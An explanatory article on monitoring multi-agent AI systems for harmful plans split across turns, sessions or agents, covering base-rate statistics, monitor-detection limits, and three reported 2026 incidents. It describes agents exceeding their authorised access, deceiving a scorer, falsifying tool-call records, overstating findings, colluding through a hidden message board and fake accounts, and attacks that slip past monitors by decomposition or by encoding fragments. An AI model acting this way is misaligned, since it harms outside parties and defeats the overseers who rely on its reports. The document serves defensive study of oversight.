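# Detecting harmful plans that build across turns or agents in multi-agent AI systems

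## Agents, monitors and harm spread over several steps

A distributed harmful plan is a set of steps that cause harm only in combination. The steps may be spread across turns of one conversation, across sessions, or across AI agents working side by side, and each step looks routine on its own. Methods for detecting such plans come partly from research on overseeing AI systems and partly from the older field of computer intrusion detection. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses three prominent incidents from a single year in which several agents contributed to an attack or an attempted attack.

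### Agents, tools and traces

An *agent* is a language model run in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a request to use a tool, and the tool's output joins the conversation before the next step (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*). A *tool* lets the model act on something outside the conversation, for instance by searching a staff directory, fetching a document or sending an email. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description that helps the model choose when to use it, and a fixed format for its inputs and results (*Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools*, 2026). The model only writes the tool's name and inputs, and the surrounding software carries out the call. This makes agents easier to monitor, because software can record or block any tool call.

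A *turn* is one message or tool call. A *trace* is the ordered record of an interaction's messages, tool calls and tool results. For business settings, *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) also includes changes to the firm's own records in the trace, and it keeps a separate file of the policies, permissions and source facts that applied at the time. An investigator needs both, because a trace may show that an agent paid a customer but not whether policy allowed the payment.

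*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), defines a system as multi-agent when more than one agent operates in it and the agents can affect what the others do or know. Agents can do this through messages or through a *shared workspace*, a store of files or settings that several agents read and write. Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a fitting name, and from then on every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list. Because the error spread through the file, a person reading only the agents' messages to one another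 would have missed how it spread.

In interviews in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that firms rarely designed their agents to work together, except in programming. Agents working for different employees instead interacted through shared documents, calendars and code, which makes workspaces all the more important.

A *monitor* is a person or program that reads some record of agents' activity and scores or flags it. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by its *view* (which part of the activity it reads, and in what form), its cadence (when it gives a score) and its scoring method. The monitor raises a flag once a score reaches a chosen threshold. A view may be as narrow as the latest message or as wide as every agent's traces merged in chronological order, and some monitors also read the numerical activity inside the model.

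### A firm with three agents

In a hypothetical firm, an access agent manages file permissions, a reporting agent compiles summaries, and a mailing agent handles correspondence. The access agent opens a customer folder to the reporting agent, which copies records from it into a new file in the shared workspace. The mailing agent then leaks the customers' data by sending that file to an address outside the firm.

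Each step has an ordinary reason. A reporting agent has to read the records it reports on and collect them in one place, and firms routinely email files to outsiders. If the firm also owed a quarterly report to an outside auditor, the access agent would open the same folder and the reporting agent would copy the same records. Up to that point, the traces of the theft and the audit can be identical. Before the email is sent, the two may differ only in who requested the file and who will receive it.

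Opening the folder and copying the records are *preparatory steps* because each creates a condition that a later harmful step needs. Sending the file is the *completing step*, which uses those conditions to cause the harm. A monitor that flags preparatory steps will also hold up the auditor's report. When Pramod and colleagues inspected flags that their monitors had raised too early, many were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. But if a monitor raises a flag only after the email is sent, it is too late to get the data back.

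The access agent opens the folder because it takes the request as legitimate. Computer security has long called this pattern the *confused deputy*: a party without a permission asks a party that holds it to act, and the holder trusts the request. Reid and colleagues consider language-model agents especially prone to this, because developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind an instruction. The access agent's trace contains a plausible request from another agent, and the mailing agent's trace contains an attachment and an address, so neither trace shows both where the records came from and where they went.

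### Turns, sessions and agents

If the firm had given all three tools to one agent, a user would ask for the access, the copy and the email one after another, and a single trace would record the whole sequence. The monitor would have all the evidence in the right order, but would still have to connect it. Pramod and colleagues build test cases of this sort from harmful goals that earlier researchers had rewritten as three to thirteen separate requests, with a median of seven.

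When the steps of a plan are spread over several sessions or accounts, no single transcript contains them all. The user might ask for access on Monday, open a fresh session for the copy on Wednesday, and send the file from a colleague's account on Friday. An agent that starts each session with an empty context cannot notice the sequence. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) examines attacks of this kind, in which subtasks run in separate agent contexts under different user accounts and each transcript looks harmless. Only someone who holds the logs of many accounts can put the steps together, and they must first work out which of a great many sessions belong to the same plan.

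When the steps are split among several agents in one system, detection depends a good deal on whether there is an orchestrator, an agent that assigns subtasks to the others. Pramod and colleagues point out that an orchestrator's own trace contains every subtask it assigns, which makes that trace the natural place to watch. If the firm in the example has no orchestrator, and its agents act on separate requests and share only a workspace, nobody has the full sequence until someone merges the three traces. Even the merged record may not be enough if the harm takes shape only when the pieces are assembled. Hu and Wang (2026) study such attacks in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, where each fragment passes inspection and a final agent joins the fragments into a malicious program.

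### Where the plan resides

The same three steps can follow from quite different intentions, or from none.

A human user may know the whole plan and tell each agent only its part. This deliberate division is called *decomposition*. An employee who wants to sell the customer list could divide the plan by hand. According to Anderson, the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude, Anthropic's language model, break the group's tasks into benign-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. The evidence of decomposition is in the requests: what one person asked for, in what order, and whether any legitimate purpose explains them all together.

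The plan may instead arrive through *prompt injection*, in which someone outside the firm places an instruction in a document that the reporting agent will read, and the agent follows it as though it came from the user. The user's messages are harmless, so the evidence is in the tool result that contains the foreign instruction and in later actions that the user's request does not explain. A monitor designed to catch malicious users can miss this attack entirely. Pramod and colleagues tested a monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the intent of the tasks in it. On a synthetic benchmark, it separated decomposed attacks from harmless work very well but did barely better than chance on planted instructions. The same model did well on both when it was given the same text but told to rate the agent's current action.

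Agents can also arrive at a plan among themselves. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs competed on price, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When the experimenters gave them a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and anyone reading the channel could have seen the agreement. The experimenters then removed all direct communication, but the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board, so the only visible sign of coordination was the pattern in their prices.

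That result is close to the remaining possibility, in which no plan exists anywhere and the word "plan" describes only the effect. Ma and colleagues give the example of a customer who receives credits from several service agents. Each credit is within the issuing agent's approval limit, but together they exceed the firm's cap on compensation. The customer data could leak in the same way. The access agent opens the whole folder because nobody has defined a narrower permission, the reporting agent copies every column by default, and the mailing agent uses a distribution list that still includes a former contractor.

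Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, measured how readily something similar happens among agents with separate tasks and no shared reward. Each agent could edit its own files but had to go through a reviewer to change anyone else's. When the reviewer became unavailable, file owners began making changes for their peers directly. Their permissions allowed this, but it bypassed the intended workflow. Across four models, this happened in 58.8% of runs on the main benchmark. Some tasks were designed so that a helpful change could damage an absent team's work. On those tasks, 43.7% of completed favours caused such damage, although a safe alternative always existed. The experiment deliberately blocked the proper route, so the figures do not indicate how often agents behave this way in ordinary firms, but they do show that it can happen without an attacker or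 an instruction to help.

In such a case there is no malice for a monitor to find, so it has to compare the outcome with a rule, which requires access to both the rule and the running total. Blame is also hard to assign. Reid and colleagues use the term *diffuse causation* for harm that comes from many individually reasonable actions with no decisive step, which an investigator can attribute only to the participating agents together. However, *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, warns that a failure in a system with many agents is not by itself evidence that their interaction caused it. Ma and colleagues therefore count a failure as an interaction failure only when specific steps in the trace connect the agents' interaction to the broken rule.

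*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly sorts risks by whether the cause is the user, the AI system, a mistake, or the structure around them. Its structural risks are harms that changing one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards would not have prevented. The compensation case does not meet this definition, because a payment system that checked the total would stop it.

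### Counting true and false alarms

Suppose the firm has 10,000 traces and 10 of them are harmful. *Recall* is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate sounds accurate. It produces this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
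| Harmless | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

A reviewer has to open about 109 alerts to find 9 real ones. *Precision*, the share of alerts that are true, is about 8%. The cause is the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are harmful, here one in a thousand. With base rate π, recall R and false-positive rate F,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Better recall would hardly improve precision. A monitor that caught all ten harmful traces would still have a precision of only 9%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 47%. Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. In his hypothetical installation, intrusions account for about 20 of a million log entries a day. A detector that caught all of them would still need a false-positive rate of about 1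 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. Axelsson expected that security staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm.

Recall and the false-positive rate both depend on the threshold, so researchers often also report the *AUROC*, which does not. The AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The monitor that judged the intent of the tasks had an AUROC of 0.52 on planted instructions, and the version that judged actions had an AUROC of 0.985.

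AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so a detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076 when 2% of sessions were attacks, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the share of harmless cases that resembled attacks moved precision between 0.039 and 0.117. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, far more than a firm is likely to see in practice.

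Tests can also allow more false alarms than a reviewer could handle. Pramod and colleagues allow a false-positive rate of up to 10%, which would mean about 1,000 false alarms for the 10,000 traces above. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding traces over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests by its own staff. Even if all of these were false alarms, the false-positive rate at that level of severity would be below 0.01%. The number of alerts does not show how many harmful cases the monitor missed.

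All these rates also depend on what counts as one case. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, about half of all harmless 72-message traces will contain at least one false flag. The choice of unit also affects recall when a plan is distributed. If an evaluator scores the firm's three agents separately, two of the three cases contain only preparatory steps, and the evaluator must decide whether a monitor that does not flag those two has made an error.

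## Three incidents in which several agents contributed to harm

The three incidents Anderson discusses differ in where the plan came from. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign of 2025, people held the plan and divided it among agents. In the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, the plan formed and spread among OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Later that month, agents in a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used accounts that agents in other runs had left behind.

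### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, and confirms a handful of successful intrusions.

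The group built its attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A human operator entered a target, and Claude, acting as orchestrator, divided the attack into technical tasks for Claude sub-agents. Some mapped the target's network and looked for weaknesses, some collected and tested login credentials, and some used those credentials to reach more machines and extract data. The system carried results between sessions and moved the attack from one phase to the next. Claude also kept notes on what it had found, so the work could resume after an interruption or pass to a different operator.

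Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators stepped in to approve the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator's review took two to ten minutes. These brief approvals would be unusually informative to a monitor that could recognise them, because they mark where preparation turned into intrusion.

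Each sub-agent had a narrow task and a cover story, which was that the operators worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing a client's defences. Apart from the attackers, only Anthropic could compare the sub-agents' sessions, and it could see only the group's use of Claude. It is unclear how much of the plan any one Claude transcript contained. Anthropic says that Claude divided the tasks, but also that Claude was one component of a larger automated system that kept track of the attack. If the group's own software held the record of the attack, Anthropic had to piece the sequence together from the sessions.

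Anthropic says only that the "sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". At its peak the operation made several requests per second, which the company cites as proof that software was driving the sessions, but it does not say whether that speed led to the detection. Anthropic's investigators spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they identified them, so they connected at least some of the evidence after the first detection. They used Claude to analyse the data, but the report does not explain how they linked sessions or accounts to one another, a task researchers have since tried to automate.

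Anderson concludes that Anthropic's monitoring failed because the group had decomposed its tasks. Anthropic puts more weight on the cover story, calling role-play "the key" to getting Claude's cooperation. The published evidence is not enough to distinguish these explanations. The difference matters for monitor design because an honest security test would involve much the same steps as the attack, as with the audit and the theft in the hypothetical firm. A monitor that had linked all the sessions would still have had to determine whether the target had agreed to the test.

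The transcripts were also an unreliable record of the damage. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work, so an investigator who relied on the transcripts would have counted too many successes.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 7, 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator. METR found that about 95% of the agents involved ran a research model that OpenAI did not intend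 to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents all installed software from a shared repository, which did not keep its users' activity separate. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages there for other agents. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by July 13 this message board had received more than 70,000 messages and files.

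The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to deceive that scorer. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

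The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search, and each stage used something that another agent had prepared:

- On July 9, agents took over a customer's rented workspace at a cloud provider, which later served as a base for the attack. The agent that had founded the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had login credentials.
- On July 10, a different agent found two working credentials exposed on the internet and posted them.
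- Early on July 11, the agent that had found the credentials discovered how to extract files from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join in.
- That afternoon, another agent gained the ability to run programs on the servers. Others spread through the company's systems from there, many of them in roles that coordinating agents had assigned.

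No single agent directed all of this. The most active organiser of the earlier projects sent about a tenth of the board's assignments while it was running, but it was not a main coordinator of the attack. Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of success, because the results would help the others. This behaviour is hard to explain by the agent's own task, so it could be a useful warning sign for a monitor that knows the task.

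GTG-1002's sub-agents had received tasks that looked legitimate, but in this incident the individual transcripts were incriminating. They recorded agents discovering the board, discussing how to cheat, and acknowledging that the attack was outside their assignment. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. A monitor would have had good reason to flag almost any one of their transcripts, but it would have needed access to the board to see whose credentials and methods the agent was using.

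But OpenAI had turned some of its safeguards off. Anderson writes that the company intentionally disabled monitoring systems during these evaluations and used models with reduced refusals, but does not name the monitoring systems. METR confirms that GPT-5.6 Sol ran without its cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and actions. METR thinks these would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but its agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards. Neither account establishes which transcript monitors would normally have been running.

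According to Anderson, OpenAI had also erased an earlier message board without detecting it. OpenAI later said in a conference presentation that its agents had been using unsanctioned boards in training since May. On June 26 an agent gained administrator access to the shared repository and, according to its transcript, came across a board where other agents were exchanging help. On July 4 the agents' traffic overloaded the repository. Staff opened a security investigation the next day, paused several evaluations and worked on the flaw that had given the agent its access. On July 6 they replaced the repository with a fresh copy, which wiped the messages. Their repairs addressed the outage and the access flaw but left the agents able to communicate. Agents were exchanging messages again by late afternoon on July 8, a day after the experiments restarted.

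Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. METR suspects an outside process ended their runs but does not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing the events. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts selected for signs of intrusion. It later searched for transcripts containing the board's location in the repository and supplied 1,196, some of them duplicates. Once investigators knew where the agents had communicated, a plain text search found nearly all the participants. METR checked this by picking 100 messages at random and looking in its transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity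 on the board.

The transcripts had gaps, but more troublingly, at least 96 of them contained falsified tool calls, where the recorded command was not the one that had run. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. Because these agents had found a way to alter the transcripts, a monitor that reads only transcripts cannot assume they are accurate.

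METR also had far too much text to read, as most transcripts were extremely long. It delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the attackers had used. These reviewing agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a malicious code change without making clear that it was deceptive, even though the change had been submitted with stolen credentials and an innocent-sounding description. METR thinks a competent human with enough time would have avoided most such errors, but METR could not have covered the material in six days without AI help.

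### The Mythos 5 test at the UK AI Security Institute

In late July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI gave them open internet access and had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off to measure the models' full abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions that targeted real people and organisations, across 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

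In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then used several fake accounts it had created to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. To the maintainer, this would have looked like the opinion of several people. Anderson describes the pressure as coordinated among agents, but AISI attributes it to one agent. The incident is therefore a harmful plan spread over many turns, in which creating the fake accounts was a preparatory step.

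Cooperation between agents was a separate, smaller matter. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that an agent had deliberately posted its login credentials where others taking the test could find them.

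A later agent's trace would show it finding a working account, but the record of who created the account and why was in another run. The public website acted as a shared workspace, even for agents that never ran at the same time.

AISI noticed the incident on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, when its security team saw data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The security team was alerted by general network monitoring, as AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code proposal, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Staff then searched all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading to compile the list of 19 actions. AISI said it had been lucky in places, because a human maintainer had refused the malicious code and a member of the public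 who was suspicious of it had opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm.

In October AISI (2026) looked again at why the model had behaved this way. The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replayed the supply-chain attack, the attempt to slip malicious code into software that others rely on. During long tasks the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added evidence to that summary that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, then let the model continue with simulated tool results. After about four such additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that attacking would cause harm and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to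 attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The original transcript and many of the replays contained statements that the maintainer was simulated, often for poor reasons. For example, Mythos 5 often took the project's file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. All the justifications the researchers classed as clearly invalid pointed towards the maintainer being simulated.

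These statements could mislead a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning, because they make an attack look like part of an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of one of its own earlier incidents. According to that analysis, the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning contained an excuse for its actions.

Newer models more often said that someone might be testing their alignment (whether they behave as intended), and models that said so generally did not attack. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this awareness may be part of the reason. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The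 researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often.

The replays examine one agent's decision to attack, not how readily an agent will use an account that another agent has left for it. The evidence on inherited preparation therefore still comes from a few runs of a single challenge.

### What the incidents can and cannot establish

A monitor that read each agent's transcript separately would have had a fair chance of catching both July incidents, because the agents' reasoning and actions were often openly suspicious. It would have been much weaker against GTG-1002, whose operators made every task look legitimate. Investigators needed records from several agents in all three cases to work out who had prepared what, but the espionage campaign is probably the only case in which they needed those records to notice anything wrong.

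The warning signs on record were mostly side effects: a long-running attack, an overloaded repository, and traffic on an unusual route. People could notice all of them without recognising that one agent was preparing a step for another. A less disruptive plan might have produced none of these signs.

This record leaves out incidents that nobody noticed, and one of Anthropic's searches shows how an incident can be missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases of Claude gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. It found a fourth, seven months old, only because staff assembling transcripts for METR came across a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million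 that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about attacks on outside systems, but less so about plans that stay inside a company's own network, which might show no signs of internet access.

The Record counted the AISI case as the third major disclosure in three weeks that AI agents had affected real systems during evaluations. The cluster may be due as much to closer searching as to more frequent incidents. Anthropic could investigate GTG-1002 only because the group used a model that Anthropic hosts. A group running a freely downloadable model on its own computers would leave the developer no comparable logs.

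The incidents also provide little evidence about how well monitors work. OpenAI had disabled monitoring and AISI had not built any for its test, so neither case shows what a working monitor would have missed. The rates also don't apply to ordinary use, because many of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible and a faulty prompt in some of AISI's runs led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. A monitor that caught most of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack would have high recall if each agent were counted separately, but the evidence would come from only one plan.

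## What a monitor can detect from a given view

Investigators needed several agents' records to reconstruct the three incidents. Hu and Wang, who study attacks divided into harmless-looking fragments, explain why a monitor may need such records just to notice that something is wrong. They prove a limit on what any monitor, from a simple filter to a human expert, can detect when it reads one part of a plan at a time. Their experiments also show that a monitor can miss the attack even when it reads every part.

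### When every part looks harmless

Dividing a harmful task does not always hide it. If one agent's message contains a recognisable piece of a malicious program, a monitor that reads only that message can flag it. Hu and Wang focus on a harder case they call *local benignness*, in which every part looks harmless in the monitor's view but the assembled whole is harmful.

Whether part of a plan is locally benign depends on the monitor's view. The email in the three-agent firm looks ordinary to a monitor that reads only the mailing agent's messages, but less so to one that also has a record of where the attachment came from. Pramod and colleagues note that watching each sub-agent's trace separately is like checking the joint trace one message at a time, so the same reasoning covers plans spread over agents and plans spread over time.

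Hu and Wang measure how harmless a part looks with the *total variation distance*. This is the most that the pass rates of harmful and harmless parts can differ on any yes-or-no test of what the view shows. Suppose 15% of the emails in data thefts and 10% of ordinary emails have an encrypted attachment, and the two groups are otherwise identical. The distance is then 0.05. It ranges from 0, when the two groups look exactly alike, to 1, when no harmful part looks like a harmless one. Parts are *indistinguishable within ε* if the distance is at most ε.

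### The limit for a single part

Let o stand for anything the monitor might see when it looks at one part. Write P(o) for the share of harmful parts that look like o, and Q(o) for the share of harmless parts that do. A monitor's rule is then a number φ(o) between 0 and 1, the probability that it raises a flag on seeing o. Recall R and the false-positive rate F are sums over everything the monitor might see:

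R = Σ φ(o) P(o)

F = Σ φ(o) Q(o)

The proof takes four steps.

1. Subtract the second line from the first: R − F = Σ φ(o) [P(o) − Q(o)].
2. Some observations are more common among harmless parts, so their terms are zero or negative. Leaving them out can only make the sum larger.
3. In the terms that remain, the bracket is positive and φ(o) is at most 1. Replacing φ(o) with 1 can again only make the sum larger.
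4. What remains is the sum of P(o) − Q(o) over everything that is more common among harmful parts. This equals the total variation distance, which is at most ε.

Therefore R − F ≤ ε. The proof holds however the monitor chooses φ, so the same limit applies to a more capable model with the same view.

With ε = 0.05 and a false-positive rate of 1%, recall cannot exceed 6%, and it may be lower. In the encrypted-attachment example, a monitor that flagged every such attachment would have a false-positive rate of 10%. To lower that rate to 1%, it would have to flag only a random tenth of them, which would reduce its recall to 1.5%. A monitor can reach 6% recall only if some recognisable feature occurs in 6% of harmful parts and 1% of harmless ones.

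Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, states the same limit in terms of *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and the share of harmless cases that the monitor does not flag. Guessing gives 50%, and no monitor can exceed 50% plus half the distance, which is 52.5% in this example. Xu adds that a monitor can reach this limit by flagging whatever is more common among harmful cases than among harmless ones. Real monitors fall short because nobody knows those frequencies for every possible message.

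The limit carries over to AUROC, which cannot exceed ½ + ε − ε²/2, or about 0.55 when ε is 0.05. A high AUROC proves that the view contains evidence, as does one far below 0.5, since the detector's scores can be reversed. An AUROC near 0.5 shows only that one particular detector found no evidence. Researchers therefore cannot establish that parts are locally benign by running a few detectors that fail, which limits what some of Hu and Wang's own experiments can show.

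### What several parts can reveal together

The proof does not apply to a monitor that reads several parts together. Suppose a firm requires two approvals for each payment, and only managers A and B can give them. In a legitimate payment, each manager gives one approval, in either order. In a fraudulent payment, the same manager gives both. If A and B are equally likely to appear at each stage, a monitor that sees only one approval cannot detect fraud, because the approval is equally likely to come from either manager whether or not the payment is fraudulent. A monitor that sees both approvals can identify every fraud by checking whether the same manager gave both.

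This is the exclusive-or pattern, which *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) presents as the standard example of information that exists only in a combination. Each input alone provides 0 bits of information about the answer, and the pair provides 1 bit, which fully determines it. The distance is 0 for each input alone and 1 for the pair.

The example works because the two approvals depend on each other. If parts are independent, meaning that one part reveals nothing about the others once it is known whether the case is harmful, then pooling them has a limit of its own. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, uses the fact that two independent parts with distances a and b have a joint distance of at most a + b − ab. Applying this repeatedly to K parts, each with a distance of at most ε, gives

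joint distance ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^K.

With ε = 0.05, the joint distance is at most about 0.14 for 3 parts and 0.92 for 50. If ε is 0, the joint distance is 0 for any number of parts. So pooling many independent parts can help a great deal, but only if each contains at least a little evidence.

How much a monitor gains from seeing the parts of a plan together depends on the kind of evidence. Suppose that 5% of harmful parts contain something that never appears in a harmless one. A monitor that waits for the first such sign would catch 92% of 50-part plans without a false alarm. Now suppose that the evidence is a feature found in 52.5% of harmful parts and 47.5% of harmless ones. The total variation distance between a harmful part and a harmless one is 0.05 in both cases. For balanced clues like the second kind, however, Kontorovich's result shows that the joint distance grows no faster than the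 square root of the number of parts, which limits it to about 0.35 for 50 parts. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that approximates the joint distance in all such cases. The formula uses the strength of the evidence in each possible observation, because the single-part distances alone do not determine the joint distance even roughly.

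Detection also depends on how a monitor combines the parts. The simplest method is to flag a trace if any part of it looks suspicious. Hu and Wang show that the recall of this method is at most K(α + ε), where K is the number of parts and α is the false-positive rate for one part. For three parts, with α at 1% and ε at 0.05, that is 18%. For 50 parts the bound exceeds 100% and so imposes no limit, but false flags also add up over that many parts, as they did in the 72-message traces. Monitors that accumulate evidence over time can use weak clues more efficiently than monitors that react to each part separately.

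Neither this formula nor Kontorovich's ceiling limits a monitor that looks for connections between dependent parts. The fragments of a malicious program are strongly dependent because they have to fit together.

### Tests on divided programs

Hu and Wang's main experiments use a published attack that places fragments of a malicious program in three agents' reports, for another agent to join and run. The researchers varied how much evidence each fragment contained. One monitor scored fragments individually by length, vocabulary and character randomness. Its AUROC was between 0.86 and 1.00 while the fragments still contained odd-looking text, but fell to 0.60 once they read like ordinary sentences. The AUROC of a monitor that tracked data flow had already dropped to chance, because the connection between source and destination was no longer visible.

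A check on the assembled fragments scored 1.000 throughout, but it looked for a coordination marker that the researchers knew the attack used, which gave it a considerable advantage. It also scored 0.857 in a control condition where the fragments did not assemble into anything. Hu and Wang think a leftover difference in length may explain that score, and they do not count it as detection.

A second experiment avoids some of these problems by using an existing benchmark. *AgentDojo* (2024) contains 97 realistic user tasks and 70 tools, and it supports add-on modules that look for planted instructions. The neural detector that Hu and Wang took from it had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 on attacks that had only been split up, but about 0.50 once the parts looked harmless. Its average score for those parts was 0.046, compared with 0.049 for harmless traffic, and it caught none of them at false-positive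 rates of 1%, 5% or 10%. A check on how the parts fitted together again scored 1.000. This experiment is the stronger evidence that single parts can lose their signal, because the trained detector could detect the same attacks when they were less disguised.

Hu and Wang also tried to detect assembled programs without knowing any marker, using a monitor trained only on harmless traffic. The monitor joined the fragments and measured, among other things, how much of the text resembled code and whether any of it would parse as a program. Its mean AUROC was 0.874 across four variants of the attack, including one with no marker. A version trained on examples of the other variants scored 1.000 on each variant left out of its training.

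Despite its AUROC of 0.874, the monitor caught only 25% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate and 6% at a 1% rate. Nearly all its success came from measuring how code-like the text was, and without that feature its AUROC fell to 0.465.

In this experiment, each fragment contained a readable slice of the program, and a single-fragment monitor designed to look for code scored 1.000. The simple single-fragment monitor's score of about 0.5 therefore doesn't show that single fragments lacked evidence. Hu and Wang report this and rely on the AgentDojo test for their claim about stronger detectors.

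### Why reading every fragment was not enough

AUROC does not measure how many attacks a monitor stops, so Hu and Wang also ran agents that could carry out the attacks and counted how many each monitor blocked before the program ran. In the main comparison, the agents used Qwen2.5-14B, an openly available model, and all 50 attacks succeeded without a monitor. The researchers set the monitors' thresholds to flag about 5% of harmless traces.

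| Monitor | Reads all fragments | Has the encoding family | Attacks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-fragment and data-flow monitors | No | No | 0 |
| Full-trace monitor | Yes | No | 0 |
| Set of common decoders | Yes | No | 0 |
| Search by a language model | Yes | No | 6 |
| Neural detector on the full trace | Yes | No | 10 |
| Monitor with the decoded content | Yes | Yes | 50 |

The fragments in these attacks encoded the program as text that resembled ordinary writing, so the joined text looked ordinary too. The full-trace monitor measured how much of the joined text looked like code. Almost none did, so the attack scored 0.013, well below the threshold of 0.061. The successful monitor first decoded the joined text into the program, then checked whether it would run and send data out.

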